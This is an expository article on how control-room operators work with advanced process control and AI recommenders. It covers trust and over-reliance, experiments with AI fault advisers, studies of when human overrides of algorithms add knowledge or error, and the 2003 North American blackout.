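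Locked limits also make it harder for operators to use private information. Under the freer policy, the crude-unit operator could cap the feed at 24,000 barrels and leave the rest of the controller running. If the feed limit were locked, she would have to switch off the controller, find an engineer in the middle of the night, or accept the higher feed. Boder says either policy may work better depending on the site and its operators, but gives no figures comparing them.

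### How often controllers are running

Oil & Gas Journal reports two averages for uptime, the share of time a controller is on. A Shell survey found 86% for advanced process control, and a study of ethylene plants by the benchmarking firm Solomon found 77%. The journal takes both figures from an article published in spring 2002, so they may not reflect plants today. The *ERTC 2025 Conference Newspaper* (2025), from the refining trade publication PTQ, still calls advanced control and real-time optimisers "often underutilised" and says that refiners turn them off when they drift, but it gives no percentage.

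A controller with 77% uptime is off for about 84 days a year, and one with 86% uptime is off for about 51. An average of 77% could mean that every controller was off for about 84 days, or that 23 out of 100 never ran and the rest ran all year. Some of the downtime will also be due to maintenance and start-ups rather than distrust.

Uptime also fails to detect clamping, because a controller with no room to move can still count as on. Oil & Gas Journal states that, with inadequate support and no monitoring, 25% of MPC applications fail within months and another 40% within about three years. The article gives no source for these percentages, and its author's employer sold the monitoring. If 65% of applications do fail and average uptime is around 80%, many of the failed controllers must still be on but no longer useful, or engineers must have later put them back into service. The article describes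 both situations.

### Trust and fading skill

In *Trust in Automation* (2004), John Lee and Katrina See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour, so an operator can rely on a controller without trusting it, as when they comply reluctantly. Lee and See argue that designers should aim for calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do, rather than as much trust as possible. Trust can also be specific to certain conditions. An operator might reasonably trust a controller's temperature predictions on a normal day but distrust them for a few hours after a change of crude.

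An invented example shows why more trust is not always better. Suppose a recommender is right 90% of the time, and operators accept 70% of its good advice and 50% of its bad advice. Rejecting good advice costs 1 unit, and accepting bad advice costs 10. The average cost per recommendation is

0.9 × 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.77

A persuasive new display then raises both acceptance rates by 20 points:

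0.9 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.7 × 10 = 0.79

The operators trust the software more, and their decisions are slightly worse. If the display had instead helped them recognise bad advice, so that they still accepted 70% of the good advice but only 30% of the bad, the cost would have fallen to 0.57. Accepting bad advice because of misplaced trust is called over-reliance, and a survey that only measures operators' trust in the software will not detect it.

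Over-reliance is harder to correct once operators are out of practice. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people lose manual control skills when they do not use them. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while someone out of practice tends to make it swing around the target. Yet operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation. Bainbridge also noted that the first operators of an automated plant may be relying on skills they learned while running it by hand, which their successors will not have.

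Shahab, Destro and Braatz (2025), in *Digital Twins in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing*, similarly argue that if operators in drug manufacturing step in only when the automation fails, they may do so at the worst possible moment, which can overwhelm even skilled people. Operators may not know whether the cause is a malfunction or a cyberattack.

Boder treats some operators' dislike of cruise control as something for training to overcome, since a controller usually holds the plant steadier. But Bainbridge's proposal gives those operators some support. She suggested giving operators a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. A plant that aims for 100% uptime would have to rely on the simulator.

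### Control-room experiments

At a 2020 chemical engineering meeting, Ranjan and Kaisare described a simulated plant for studying how people work with model predictive control (MPC). In *A Testbed for Studying the Interactions between Model Predictive Control (MPC)*, they write that few studies try to measure the difficulties operators have with MPC. There is more evidence on AI advisers that help during faults.

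Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested such an adviser on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them doing a master's in chemical engineering. Of these, 23 had only on-screen procedures, and the other 25 also had the AI adviser. The adviser used a probabilistic model of the plant to diagnose the fault and choose the action, and a trained network to suggest an exact setting. It showed the network's value only if that value fell within the range the probabilistic model recommended.

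Each participant faced three faults. In two of them, pressure fell in a methanol tank because of a fault in its nitrogen supply. In the third, a temperature control failed and the reactor could overheat while a field operator dealt with the cause. The table gives the average times to the first control action and to the corrective action, apparently in seconds.

| Fault | Action | Without AI | With AI |
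|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | First | 276 | 107 |
| Pressure control | Corrective | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen source | First | 267 | 63 |
| Nitrogen source | Corrective | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | First | 190 | 117 |
| Temperature control | Corrective | 788 | 680 |

The group with AI was faster on average every time, but the difference was statistically significant only for the first action in the two tank faults and the corrective action in the nitrogen-source fault. Neither difference was significant for the most complicated fault.

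The faster group, which used the AI, also seemed to understand less of what was going on. Mietkiewicz and colleagues measured situation awareness, meaning how well people grasp the state of the plant and what will happen next. The AI group scored significantly lower on questions asked during the task, but the groups did not differ significantly when they rated their own awareness afterwards, so people may not have noticed what they were missing. Overall workload was about the same, although the AI group reported less frustration. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest using such advice when time is short and encouraging operators to work through the procedures when it is not.

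A second analysis of the experiment, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), is less favourable. The two groups recovered the plant about equally well and with similar consequences. The AI group acted faster and more accurately, but the group without AI scored higher for overall performance. That score is hard to interpret because it was a grade based on recovery time, and the AI group's recovery times were shorter. According to the paper's summary, the adviser also increased situation awareness, but in the comparison of the groups, awareness was lower with the adviser.

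Eye-tracking showed that people with the adviser tended to look at its suggestions instead of the procedures, though some used only the procedures and others checked the advice against them. Within the AI group, Abbas and colleagues found that participants who rated the adviser as easier to understand tended to have higher situation awareness. This is a correlation among about two dozen people, and participants who understood the plant better may also have found the advice easier to follow.

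Abbas and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment, in which 32 graduate students used a support system to identify the right procedure for abnormal events in a nuclear plant. The system reduced both errors and decision time by 25%. According to Mietkiewicz and colleagues, that experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it could not have detected the same trade-off.

Abbas and colleagues treated the network's suggested values as optimal for the formaldehyde plant, so their experiment shows how people perform with good advice but provides little evidence about whether they would notice bad advice. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) tested that directly in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, although not in a plant. They ran two online studies with 90 people each, in which participants decided whether to land a probe on Mars with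 help from an AI adviser. The adviser was always right in one study and right 60% of the time in the other. Participants, who had no time limit, gave their own verdict, saw the adviser's, and then made a final decision.

Some participants first saw three screens of context about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle of entry. The unreliable adviser failed only in certain weather, so the context helped participants work out when to doubt it. Those with context agreed with wrong advice significantly less often (p = 0.0006), but even at best they still agreed with it about 40% of the time. Asking people to mark each of six charts of the proposed landing as good, bad or uncertain had no significant effect on how often they agreed with wrong advice.

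The context changed what participants did, but it did not significantly change how much they said they trusted the adviser (p = 0.48). It also took more mental effort. The improvement came from information about the situation rather than an explanation of how the adviser worked. A similar display for a plant model might warn operators that the current feed is outside the model's validity range.

Plant operators may behave differently from students and online volunteers because they have years of experience with one unit and live with the consequences of their decisions. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning question more generally whether existing data on human performance can guide design decisions in complex workplaces.

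### Displays that explain the controller

Operators often have to piece together what a controller is doing from several screens. According to PTQ's *Q4 2024 Issue* (2024), operators of the catalytic cracker at the Deer Park refinery used to move between separate interfaces for the controller, the optimiser and an estimator of product quality. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002) reports a study of operators' tasks, which found that MPC displays relied on tables of numbers. A table can list every value and limit, but an operator has to work out which limit is making the controller move. Guerlain and colleagues designed a support system for these operators and, according to Ranjan and Kaisare, recommended visual representations. Ranjan and Kaisare's test plant has a table-based MPC screen and records every keystroke and mouse movement, so researchers could use it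 to compare tables with visual displays.

Forbes and colleagues recommend showing operators the controller's predicted path for the process and highlighting the constraints that keep a variable off target. In the dryer example, the screen could highlight that the later section's steam is at its limit and draw the predicted paths of both moisture readings. The operator would know in advance that the size-press reading would fall. A predicted path also lets the operator notice prediction errors as they happen.

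*A Human–Machine Interface for Efficient and Stable Blast Furnace Operation* (Hashimoto, Masuda and colleagues, 2026) goes further, describing an interface that predicts how the furnace would respond to changes operators propose. The interface, developed by the Japanese steelmaker JFE and Delft University of Technology, also has a graphical mass and energy balance that links the quantities operators can change to the ones they want to control. It is meant to keep the temperature of the molten iron and the production rate near their targets while limiting the pressure drop and still using the operators' skills. Hashimoto and colleagues consider it useful for choosing control actions.

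Arguments for explaining a model's advice in industry often rest on trust. PTQ's *Q4 2025 Issue* (2025), for example, says that tools for explaining a model can help build trust in its decisions, but it gives no numbers. To test whether a display improves decisions, researchers would need to include some wrong advice and count how often operators reject it, as Srivastava and colleagues did.

If the crude-unit operator tries out 25,000 barrels a day on a screen that uses the plant model's predictions, the predicted temperatures will stay within limits because the model assumes the exchanger is clean. The screen would help her more if it listed that assumption, because she could then see that it is the part of the model she disagrees with.

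## When an override adds knowledge and when it adds error

When the crude-unit operator refuses 25,000 barrels a day, she adds knowledge if the exchanger is fouled, but error if a maintenance crew has already cleaned it. The best measurements of how often overrides help come from outside process plants, in studies of judges in a bail court, merchants at a car-parts retailer, doctors in emergency departments and volunteers in online experiments.

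The percentages from these studies probably don't apply to a control room, where an operator may have worked on the same column for twenty years. The typical mistakes are more likely to apply, because they come from how people combine their own judgement with a recommendation. The methods can also be used in a plant, but less easily, because an override changes the result that would show whether it was right.

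### Giving the model a constant weight

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, studied people who had an algorithm's prediction and sometimes knew something that the algorithm did not. They expected people to take a weighted average of the two predictions:

final = (1 − w) × model + w × own

People make a mistake called naive advice weighting when they give the algorithm's advice the same weight every time. They then stay too close to the algorithm when they have valuable private information and stray too far from it when they have none.

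Suppose a model predicts 100 in each of ten cases. In nine of them, the true value is 100, but the operator estimates 110. In the tenth, the true value is 130, and she knows it. If she always gives her own estimate a weight of 0.3, her final answer is 103 in the first nine cases and 109 in the tenth.

| Rule | Error in the nine cases | Error in the tenth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant weight of 0.3 | 9 × 3 = 27 | 21 | 48 |
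| Always follow the model | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Override only in the tenth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The total error is 30 + 60w for any constant weight w, so the best constant weight is zero. Although this operator has important knowledge, she would do better to ignore it than to mix a little of her own opinion into every answer. With errors of these sizes, listening to her every time would beat ignoring her only if she had real information in more than a quarter of cases.

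The result also depends on how costs grow with the size of the error. If costs grow with the square of the error, always following the model costs 900 and a constant weight of 0.3 costs 522. The best constant weight is 0.5, which costs 450. Overriding only in the tenth case still costs nothing. Losses grow roughly this way near a smooth peak in profit, so an operator who habitually settles halfway between the model's figure and their own may do less harm than the table suggests.

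In the first of three experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see the algorithm's predictions. Constant weighting increased their errors by 20% to 61%. In the second experiment, the researchers showed people which inputs the algorithm used, without explaining how it worked, and errors fell by 25%. In the third, they steered people away from averaging and towards using private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, which cut errors by 34%.

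The crude-unit operator could average too, by settling on 24,500 barrels. If the exchanger is fouled, that may still be too much, and if it is clean, the refinery gives up half the gain for nothing. A clamp left on after it is no longer needed has a similar effect, because it limits the controller by the same amount whether or not the operator knows something that day. The second experiment supports showing operators what the model includes, such as its assumption that the exchangers are clean. But an operator also has to judge whether her own information is still true, and a list of the model's inputs won't help her do that.

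### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misjudge how much a recommendation adds to what they already know. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the effect of AI advice as the value of the information it adds to the person's own, minus a penalty for combining the two badly. Advice makes decisions worse when the penalty is larger than the added value.

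Their penalty comes from correlation neglect, treating the advice as independent evidence when it partly rests on facts the person has already used. In an invented example, there is a 1% chance that a flange is leaking. A field operator notices a smell that is ten times as likely with a leak as without one, which raises the odds from 1:99 to 10:99, a chance of about 9%. The recommender then reports that slightly less material is leaving the unit than entering it, which is also ten times as likely with a leak. If the two clues are independent, the odds become 100:99, a chance of about 50%. A plant that stops to inspect when the chance of a leak exceeds 30% would stop for both clues together but not for either alone.

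Now suppose the operator smelled nothing and suspected a leak only because he had looked at the same flow meters the recommender uses. The recommender's report adds nothing, and the chance of a leak is still 9%. If he treats the report as a second clue, he will stop the plant because of one set of meters. When an operator and a recommender agree, it therefore matters whether they are relying on the same instruments.

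Amin and colleagues define overlap as the share of the AI's information that the person already has. When overlap is low, advice helps even people who ignore this overlap. At intermediate overlap, a weak AI makes their decisions worse, so it is better to withhold its advice until the AI improves. When overlap is high, advice never helps enough to be worth giving, and the decision should go to either the person or the AI alone.

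In this model, if the AI keeps improving while people get no better at using it, automation eventually becomes the better choice at every level of overlap. This holds only if the AI improves by gaining information about the question. A plant model with a larger network but the same instruments may gain very little, like the seven soft sensors at the Nanjing settling tank, which all failed when a hidden condition changed. Someone would also have to measure the overlap in any real control room, because the theory doesn't supply it.

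### Judges who overrode a risk score

Bail judges decide which defendants to release before trial. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in one city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges were legally required to consider only the risk that a released defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. An algorithm scored this risk from facts such as the defendant's age at first arrest and number of pending charges, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

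A judge may override because she thinks the algorithm has misjudged a defendant, or because she wants to release fewer people in general. To separate the two, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

Δ = M(judge) − M(algorithm)

M is the share of released defendants who miss court or are arrested again. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, her choice is compared with releasing the 80% who have the lowest risk scores. A positive Δ means her choice was worse than the algorithm's.

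The comparison is incomplete because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and nobody can observe what they would have done. The court's rota helped Angelova and colleagues estimate misconduct rates that include these people. Within a given kind of shift, cases reached judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that among defendants below a certain score, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 16%. Extending the line to a release rate of 100% gives an estimate of 18% for the whole group. Angelova and colleagues made such estimates at many score cutoffs.

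Overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15% of the average rate. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of judges did no better than if they had overridden it at random.

The better and weaker judges had similar years of experience and overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants who looked similar in the recorded data. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges detained more low-risk defendants, although that case gave little information about the next one. In a survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges gave far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health,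 drug use and financial resources.

An operator who has just been through a trip might likewise hold back a healthy unit for the next few shifts. But the 90% figure is a poor guide to operators, because the judges usually decided before the hearing, from a written report. Most of their private information was a few extra facts in that report, whereas an operator can walk out to the pump and listen to it.

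The comparison at equal release rates would be useful in a plant. Suppose an operator runs the feed 2% below the recommendation on average, sometimes following it and sometimes going well below. Her results should be compared with those from running the feed 2% below the recommendation every day. If the plant does equally well either way, she may have good reasons for the margin, but her choice of when to go lower doesn't improve the results.

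Shift rotas might also provide some of the randomness, since crews rotate regardless of which crude is in the tank. But each crew inherits the settings and problems left by the one before, so its results partly reflect the previous crew's work. An analyst can conclude little without random assignment. When Angelova and colleagues allowed for the detained defendants all behaving well or all misbehaving if released, and assumed nothing more, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. Even with random assignment, their estimates for individual judges were mostly too imprecise to identify the good ones, and a plant with twenty operators would have the same difficulty.

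### Merchants and new products

For *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) worked with an American retailer whose software forecast demand for each car part in each store and flagged poor sellers for removal. The merchants who chose the stock rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the merchants' overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, so the researchers could compare the results. The trial covered more than 30,000 products.

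According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, stores that followed the overrides were 5.77% less profitable, but for parts new to the market, overrides increased profitability by more than 23%. Most of the parts were older, so the average mainly reflected their results. A company that looked only at the overall figure might have banned all overrides and lost the valuable ones.

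Kesavan and Kushwaha suggest this happens because new parts have no sales history for the software to learn from, while merchants can ask suppliers how the parts are selling. Car dealerships handle repairs under warranty, so the manufacturers who supply them hear about early demand first. Interviews confirmed that merchants and suppliers often discuss how new parts are selling. The experiment did not vary who talked to whom, so it supports this explanation but does not prove it.

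The nearest equivalents in a plant are a new catalyst, an unfamiliar feed or a restart after major maintenance. The plant model has little data for these conditions and may be outside its validity range. The operators may not know better, since they may never have run the plant that way either. The merchants had suppliers to ask. An operator who has spoken to staff at a sister plant that already uses the catalyst has a similar source of knowledge, unlike one who is guessing.

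Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, reach a related conclusion by theory. In their example, software tells a filling station to charge $5.10 a gallon, but the manager won't go above $5.00 because the station round the corner charges $4.80. The price is then

min(algorithm, cap)

A clamp on the crude unit's feed has the same form, with 25,000 as the algorithm's answer and 24,000 as the cap. If the algorithm gets closer to the best decision as it gets more data, and the person's rule stays the same, the cap usually brings no benefit in the long run. It can still help when the algorithm lacks information about the plant, such as a constraint, when its equations have the wrong form, or when its data are contaminated, for example by a bad sensor.

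More data of the same kind will not fix these faults, so a cap may remain useful for years if it is well chosen. Chen and colleagues worked out their conditions for simple rules and linear regression, and those conditions cannot be used to check whether the operator's cap of 24,000 is right.

### Testing for information the records lack

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information the algorithm lacks. An operator who can only tell that a column is "hotter than usual" or "colder than usual" is less precise than a thermometer, but she might be responding to something that no instrument measures. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this kind of information.

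Let X be the recorded data, Ŷ the expert's prediction and Y what happens. The test starts from the hypothesis that, given the recorded data, the prediction contains no further information about the outcome:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Suppose operators predict whether each laboratory sample will pass or fail, and nobody changes the plant because of their predictions. The test would run as follows:

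1. Pair samples taken when the recorded conditions were identical or very close.
2. Count how many of the operators' predictions were wrong. This is their loss.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it comes up heads, swap the two predictions. Count the wrong predictions again.
4. Repeat step 3 many times and work out how often the shuffled predictions do at least as well as the real ones. That share is the p-value.

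If the operators know only what is in the records, swapping their predictions for two samples with identical records should not matter. If they know more, the swap will usually make the predictions less accurate.

If there are five pairs, each with one pass and one failure, and the operators correctly predicted which was which every time, every swap raises the loss. A coin toss decides whether to swap each pair, so there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely outcomes. Only the one with no swaps does as well as the operators, so p = 1/32, or about 3%. If they had got one pair the wrong way round, 6 of the 32 outcomes would do at least as well, and p would be 19%. Alur and colleagues break ties at random, which gives smaller values. Pairs with two identical predictions or two identical outcomes contribute nothing, because a swap leaves the loss unchanged.

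Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors decided whom to admit. A hospital could instead admit everyone whose standard risk score, calculated from nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure, is above a threshold. For either method, admitting a patient counted as correct if the patient went on to need urgent treatment, die or return within 30 days, and sending a patient home counted as correct if none of these happened.

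| Decision rule | Patients admitted | Decisions correct | Share of serious cases admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% |

The doctors ranked last on accuracy, but they were using information that the score did not include. Alur and colleagues took 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. The swap increased the errors in 42 pairs and reduced them in 2 (p < 0.001). The doctors may have considered whether a patient took blood thinners, which the score ignores, but the test cannot identify the information they used. It also cannot show whether any individual doctor used such information.

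The doctors' low accuracy partly reflects the danger of sending home someone who is bleeding badly. Operators' overrides can have low accuracy for the same reason. If refusing good advice costs 1 unit and accepting bad advice costs 10, as in the earlier example about trust, refusing is cheaper on average whenever the chance that the advice is bad exceeds 1 in 11. An operator could therefore be wrong in 85% of her overrides and still save the plant money, which a count of correct overrides would not show.

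In 2024 Alur and others published a method for using such information selectively. As Amin and colleagues describe it, the method finds groups of cases that one predictor cannot distinguish and uses the other's predictions within those groups. Suppose a plant model predicts the same purity for every sample taken at low feed rates, while the operators' predictions separate the good samples from the bad. The plant could then use the operators' predictions at low feed rates and the model's at other rates. This would avoid the constant weight, but the plant must first collect both sets of predictions and the actual results for the same cases.

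A plant has hundreds of instruments, so no two hours are nearly identical, and Alur and colleagues say their test does not scale well to so many inputs. Engineers can instead pair cases for which the model made the same prediction, which tests whether operators add anything beyond the model's prediction. Another problem is that plant data come in long stretches of similar conditions. If an exchanger stays fouled for a fortnight, five successful pairs from that fortnight may be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

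### The advice that nobody tried

Alur and colleagues' test assumes that the prediction does not affect the outcome. An override is meant to affect it.

In the earlier example of the cavitating pump, operators slowed the pump when they heard a noise, and trips were still more common in slowed hours (5%) than at full speed (1.2%). If engineers treated each slowing as a prediction that the pump would trip, they might well conclude from the test that the operators knew something the records lacked. They would be correct, because the operators could hear the noise. But the records would look the same if there were no noise and slowing the pump caused the extra trips.

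Now suppose slowing the pump worked better and cut the trip rate in those hours to 1.2%. Slowed and full-speed hours would then have the same trip rate, so the test would detect no private information, even though the operators would be preventing more trips than before.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial involving 1,037 students at Georgia State University. A randomly chosen half had specially trained advisors, who used an algorithm that flags students at risk. After six years, that half had a graduation rate 7% higher than the other half. The trial also ran at ten other institutions, none of which had significant benefits. Because the students were assigned at random, the comparison shows that the programme worked at Georgia State, but not whether the advisors' own judgement contributed.

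They call an action expertly targeted if it helps the student, if the advisor chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and if the circumstances that information describes make the action more helpful. One student could not walk long distances for medical reasons, so the advisor worked out a timetable with classrooms close together, which would do little for most students.

Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on recorded circumstances, actions and results cannot establish that an action was expertly targeted. They construct two situations that produce the same data, though the action is expertly targeted in only one of them. A statistical link between the action and the result may mean that the action changed the result, that whoever chose the action used unrecorded information, or both, so it doesn't show that the action helped. For example, advisors may give the most help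 to students in a crisis, who then get worse marks than other students even if the help worked.

The researchers used an adapted version of the swap test and found such a link for five of the 20 kinds of action that advisors could log. Twenty tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce one false positive on average by chance alone, so five is more than chance would suggest, though some of the five may still be false. The researchers estimate that about two thirds of the actions taken were plausibly expert. The advisors' written comments support this estimate because they often mention money troubles or personal circumstances that the algorithm had no record of. An override log without reasons would lack this supporting evidence.

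The swap test can miss expertise if an action exactly cancels the danger that prompted it. Schechtman and colleagues consider exact cancellation quite rare. It may be less rare in a control room, where operators spend much of their time trying to cancel disturbances. Their knowledge becomes harder to detect in the data as they get better at this.

The value of a single override is

result with the override − result with the advice

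and the log contains only the first of these. Suppose operators at two plants each refuse 100 recommendations, and each refusal costs 1 unit of profit. At the first plant, one of the recommendations would have caused 200 units of damage. At the second, all of them were safe. The overrides gained the first plant 100 units and lost the second 100, but both logs show 100 quiet shifts.

Chen and colleagues cite a theoretical study by de Véricourt and Gurkan in which a person who can overrule an AI but never deliberately tests it may never learn which of them is better.

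Accidents are also too rare for simple comparisons. Suppose a policy of allowing overrides halves the chance of a serious incident from 1 in 1,000 shifts to 1 in 2,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a plant would need roughly

n = 7.8 × (0.001 + 0.0005)/(0.001 − 0.0005)² ≈ 47,000

shifts under each policy. At three shifts a day, that is 43 years with overrides and another 43 without. Engineers could count more frequent events, such as alarms or brief excursions past a limit, but an override that prevents many small excursions will not necessarily prevent the rare large one.

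Where both choices are safe, a plant could copy the retailer's experiment. If the recommender suggests one steam flow, the operator prefers another, and the product would meet its specification with either, staff could flip a coin to choose that day's flow. The plant would need to run long enough at each flow for the column to settle, and someone would have to correct for changes in feed. After some months, the plant would have results for the recommender's advice on days when the operator disagreed with it.

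Nobody should use a coin toss to decide whether to follow a recommendation that might damage equipment or hurt someone. It may be possible to test the operator's belief instead of the advice. For example, while the crude unit stays at 24,000 barrels, a temporary thermometer between its exchangers could show whether one of them has lost heat transfer. That would settle whether the operator is right about the fouling, but not whether the other exchangers could still make up the lost heat at 25,000 barrels.

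## Accidents in which the plant differed from its representation

Investigators have reconstructed a 2003 blackout and a 2005 refinery explosion almost minute by minute. In the blackout, a regional coordinator's software calculated the state of the grid from a model with the wrong lines in service. At the refinery, the crew relied on a faulty level instrument. Neither accident involved an AI recommender, but both illustrate how correct information can be lost or overruled when a plant differs from its representation in the control room. They don't indicate how often this happens, because nobody investigates disagreements that are settled in time.

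### What a state estimator does

Control rooms have measurements from only some of a grid's lines and substations. A state estimator is software that combines these measurements with a model of the network to calculate the voltage at every substation and the flow on every line. It looks for the set of voltages x that minimises

Σ ((z − h(x))/σ)²

where z is a measurement, h(x) is the model's prediction of it, and σ is the measurement's typical error. A second program, contingency analysis, starts from the result and simulates the loss of one line or generator after another to find any overloads that would follow. Operators need to know this because grid rules require them to keep the system able to survive any single loss. After a loss, they have 30 minutes to get it ready for the next one.

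The estimator can adjust the voltages, but it normally takes as given which lines are in service, and that determines the form of h. In a constructed example, three identical lines join substations A, B and C in a triangle. A flow of 300 megawatts (MW) enters at A and leaves at B, and nobody supplies or uses power at C. Normally 200 MW takes the direct line and 100 MW goes round by C. Then the line from A to C trips, so all 300 MW takes the direct line, but the model still has A–C in service. In a simplified calculation that gives the four measurements equal weight, the best fit is:

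| Quantity | Measured (MW) | Estimated (MW) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow from A to B | 300 | 210 | −90 |
| Flow from C to B | 0 | 90 | +90 |
| Power entering at A | 300 | 330 | +30 |
| Power entering at C | 0 | −30 | −30 |

All four measurements are correct, but each appears to be wrong by 30 to 90 MW, and none of them is on A–C, the line that caused the mismatch. Once someone marks A–C as out of service, the model fits all four exactly. It is easy to guess which of three lines to mark, but one model of the eastern North American grid in 2003 had more than 55,000 lines and transformers.

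### The blackout of 14 August 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003 hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people, and some places had no power for two days (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada*, 2003). It began in northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran the grid and a regional coordinator, the Midwest ISO, monitored its reliability. A neighbouring coordinator, PJM, did the same for other utilities, including American Electric Power (AEP). The times below come from the Task Force's final report, *August 14th Blackout*.

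| Time | On the grid | In the control rooms |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | | The Midwest ISO's state estimator produces a result with too large a mismatch |
| 13:07 | | An analyst has corrected the model but leaves the estimator's automatic runs switched off |
| 13:31 | Eastlake 5, a large generator near Cleveland, trips | |
| 14:02 | The Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio touches a tree and trips | The Midwest ISO does not find out |
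| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's alarms stop working soon after this |
| 14:27 | The Star–South Canton line trips and reconnects | AEP phones FirstEnergy about it at 14:32 |
| 14:40 | | The Midwest ISO restarts the automatic runs, but the estimator finds no valid solution |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips | Neither FirstEnergy nor the Midwest ISO notices |
| 15:32 | The Hanna–Juniper line trips | |
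| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good | The Midwest ISO gets a valid contingency analysis |
| 15:42 | | A FirstEnergy operator tells IT staff that the computers are not updating |
| 16:06 | The Sammis–Star line trips, and the failure spreads across the north-east | |

The first bad result came from a line in the Midwest ISO's own region. The line was out of service, but nobody had yet set up the automatic link that would have updated its status in the model. The analyst turned off the automatic runs, which happened every five minutes, while he found and fixed the error. He then went to lunch without turning them back on.

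The Stuart–Atlanta line then caused the same problem. It belonged to a utility under PJM, and its status did not reach the Midwest ISO's model automatically either. At 15:09 an engineer suggested that this line was the problem, but an operator mistakenly replied that it was in service. The engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to get a solution on that assumption, until the operator phoned PJM and learned that the line had tripped.

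The Task Force found by simulation that the loss of Stuart–Atlanta had no significant effect on power flows in FirstEnergy's area. It mattered only because it stopped the estimator. The Midwest ISO's staff could see that the estimator had failed. But another of their tools, which monitored selected groups of lines, kept producing results as if Harding–Chamberlin were still in service, so it predicted no overload if Hanna–Juniper failed.

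FirstEnergy's operators did not know their alarms had failed. The rest of their control system went on collecting correct data and sending it to the Midwest ISO and AEP. But the operators had no wall map of the network and would have had to search many separate screens to find a tripped line. They saw no reason to search, because they took the absence of alarms to mean nothing had changed. IT staff restarted a failed server at 15:08 and thought they had solved the problem, but they did not check with the control room that the alarms were working. Nobody consulted FirstEnergy's own estimator and contingency analysis that afternoon.

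The operators therefore judged what callers told them against an alarm system that had stopped working. When AEP called about Star–South Canton, FirstEnergy's operator had no sign of a trip. AEP called again at 15:19 and got the same answer, although an AEP technician had confirmed the trip at the substation. A minute later, AEP's staff decided to treat their own equipment's correct record of the trip as a "fluke". From 15:35, power stations and another control centre called about spikes and bumps. One FirstEnergy operator thought this might be "somebody else's problem". The operators rarely told each other about these calls, and one of them worked across the hall from the others, so they took a long time to connect the reports.

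Some of the calls were wrong or out of date. A tree-trimming crew saw the Hanna–Juniper line touch a tree but reported it as Eastlake–Juniper, which ran nearby. The operator correctly saw power flowing on Eastlake–Juniper, which seemed to contradict the crew's report. At 15:36, four minutes after Hanna–Juniper had failed, the Midwest ISO called about what would happen if it failed.

The control rooms also disagreed about limits. At 15:56 PJM phoned to say it thought Sammis–Star was above its emergency limit, but FirstEnergy could not confirm this. FirstEnergy's emergency limit for the line was 1,310 megavolt-amperes, while PJM, the Midwest ISO and AEP used 1,076. Even if they had all measured the same flow of 1,200, they could have disagreed about whether there was an emergency, because 1,200 is 8% below FirstEnergy's limit and 12% above the limit the others used.

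All these limits assumed that the space under the lines was clear. The Harding–Chamberlin, Hanna–Juniper and Star–South Canton lines tripped at 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings because each touched a tree that had grown too tall. No state estimator could have detected the overgrown trees from flows and voltages. FirstEnergy inspected its lines from the air twice a year, but the distance between a tree and the wire over it is hard to judge from above.

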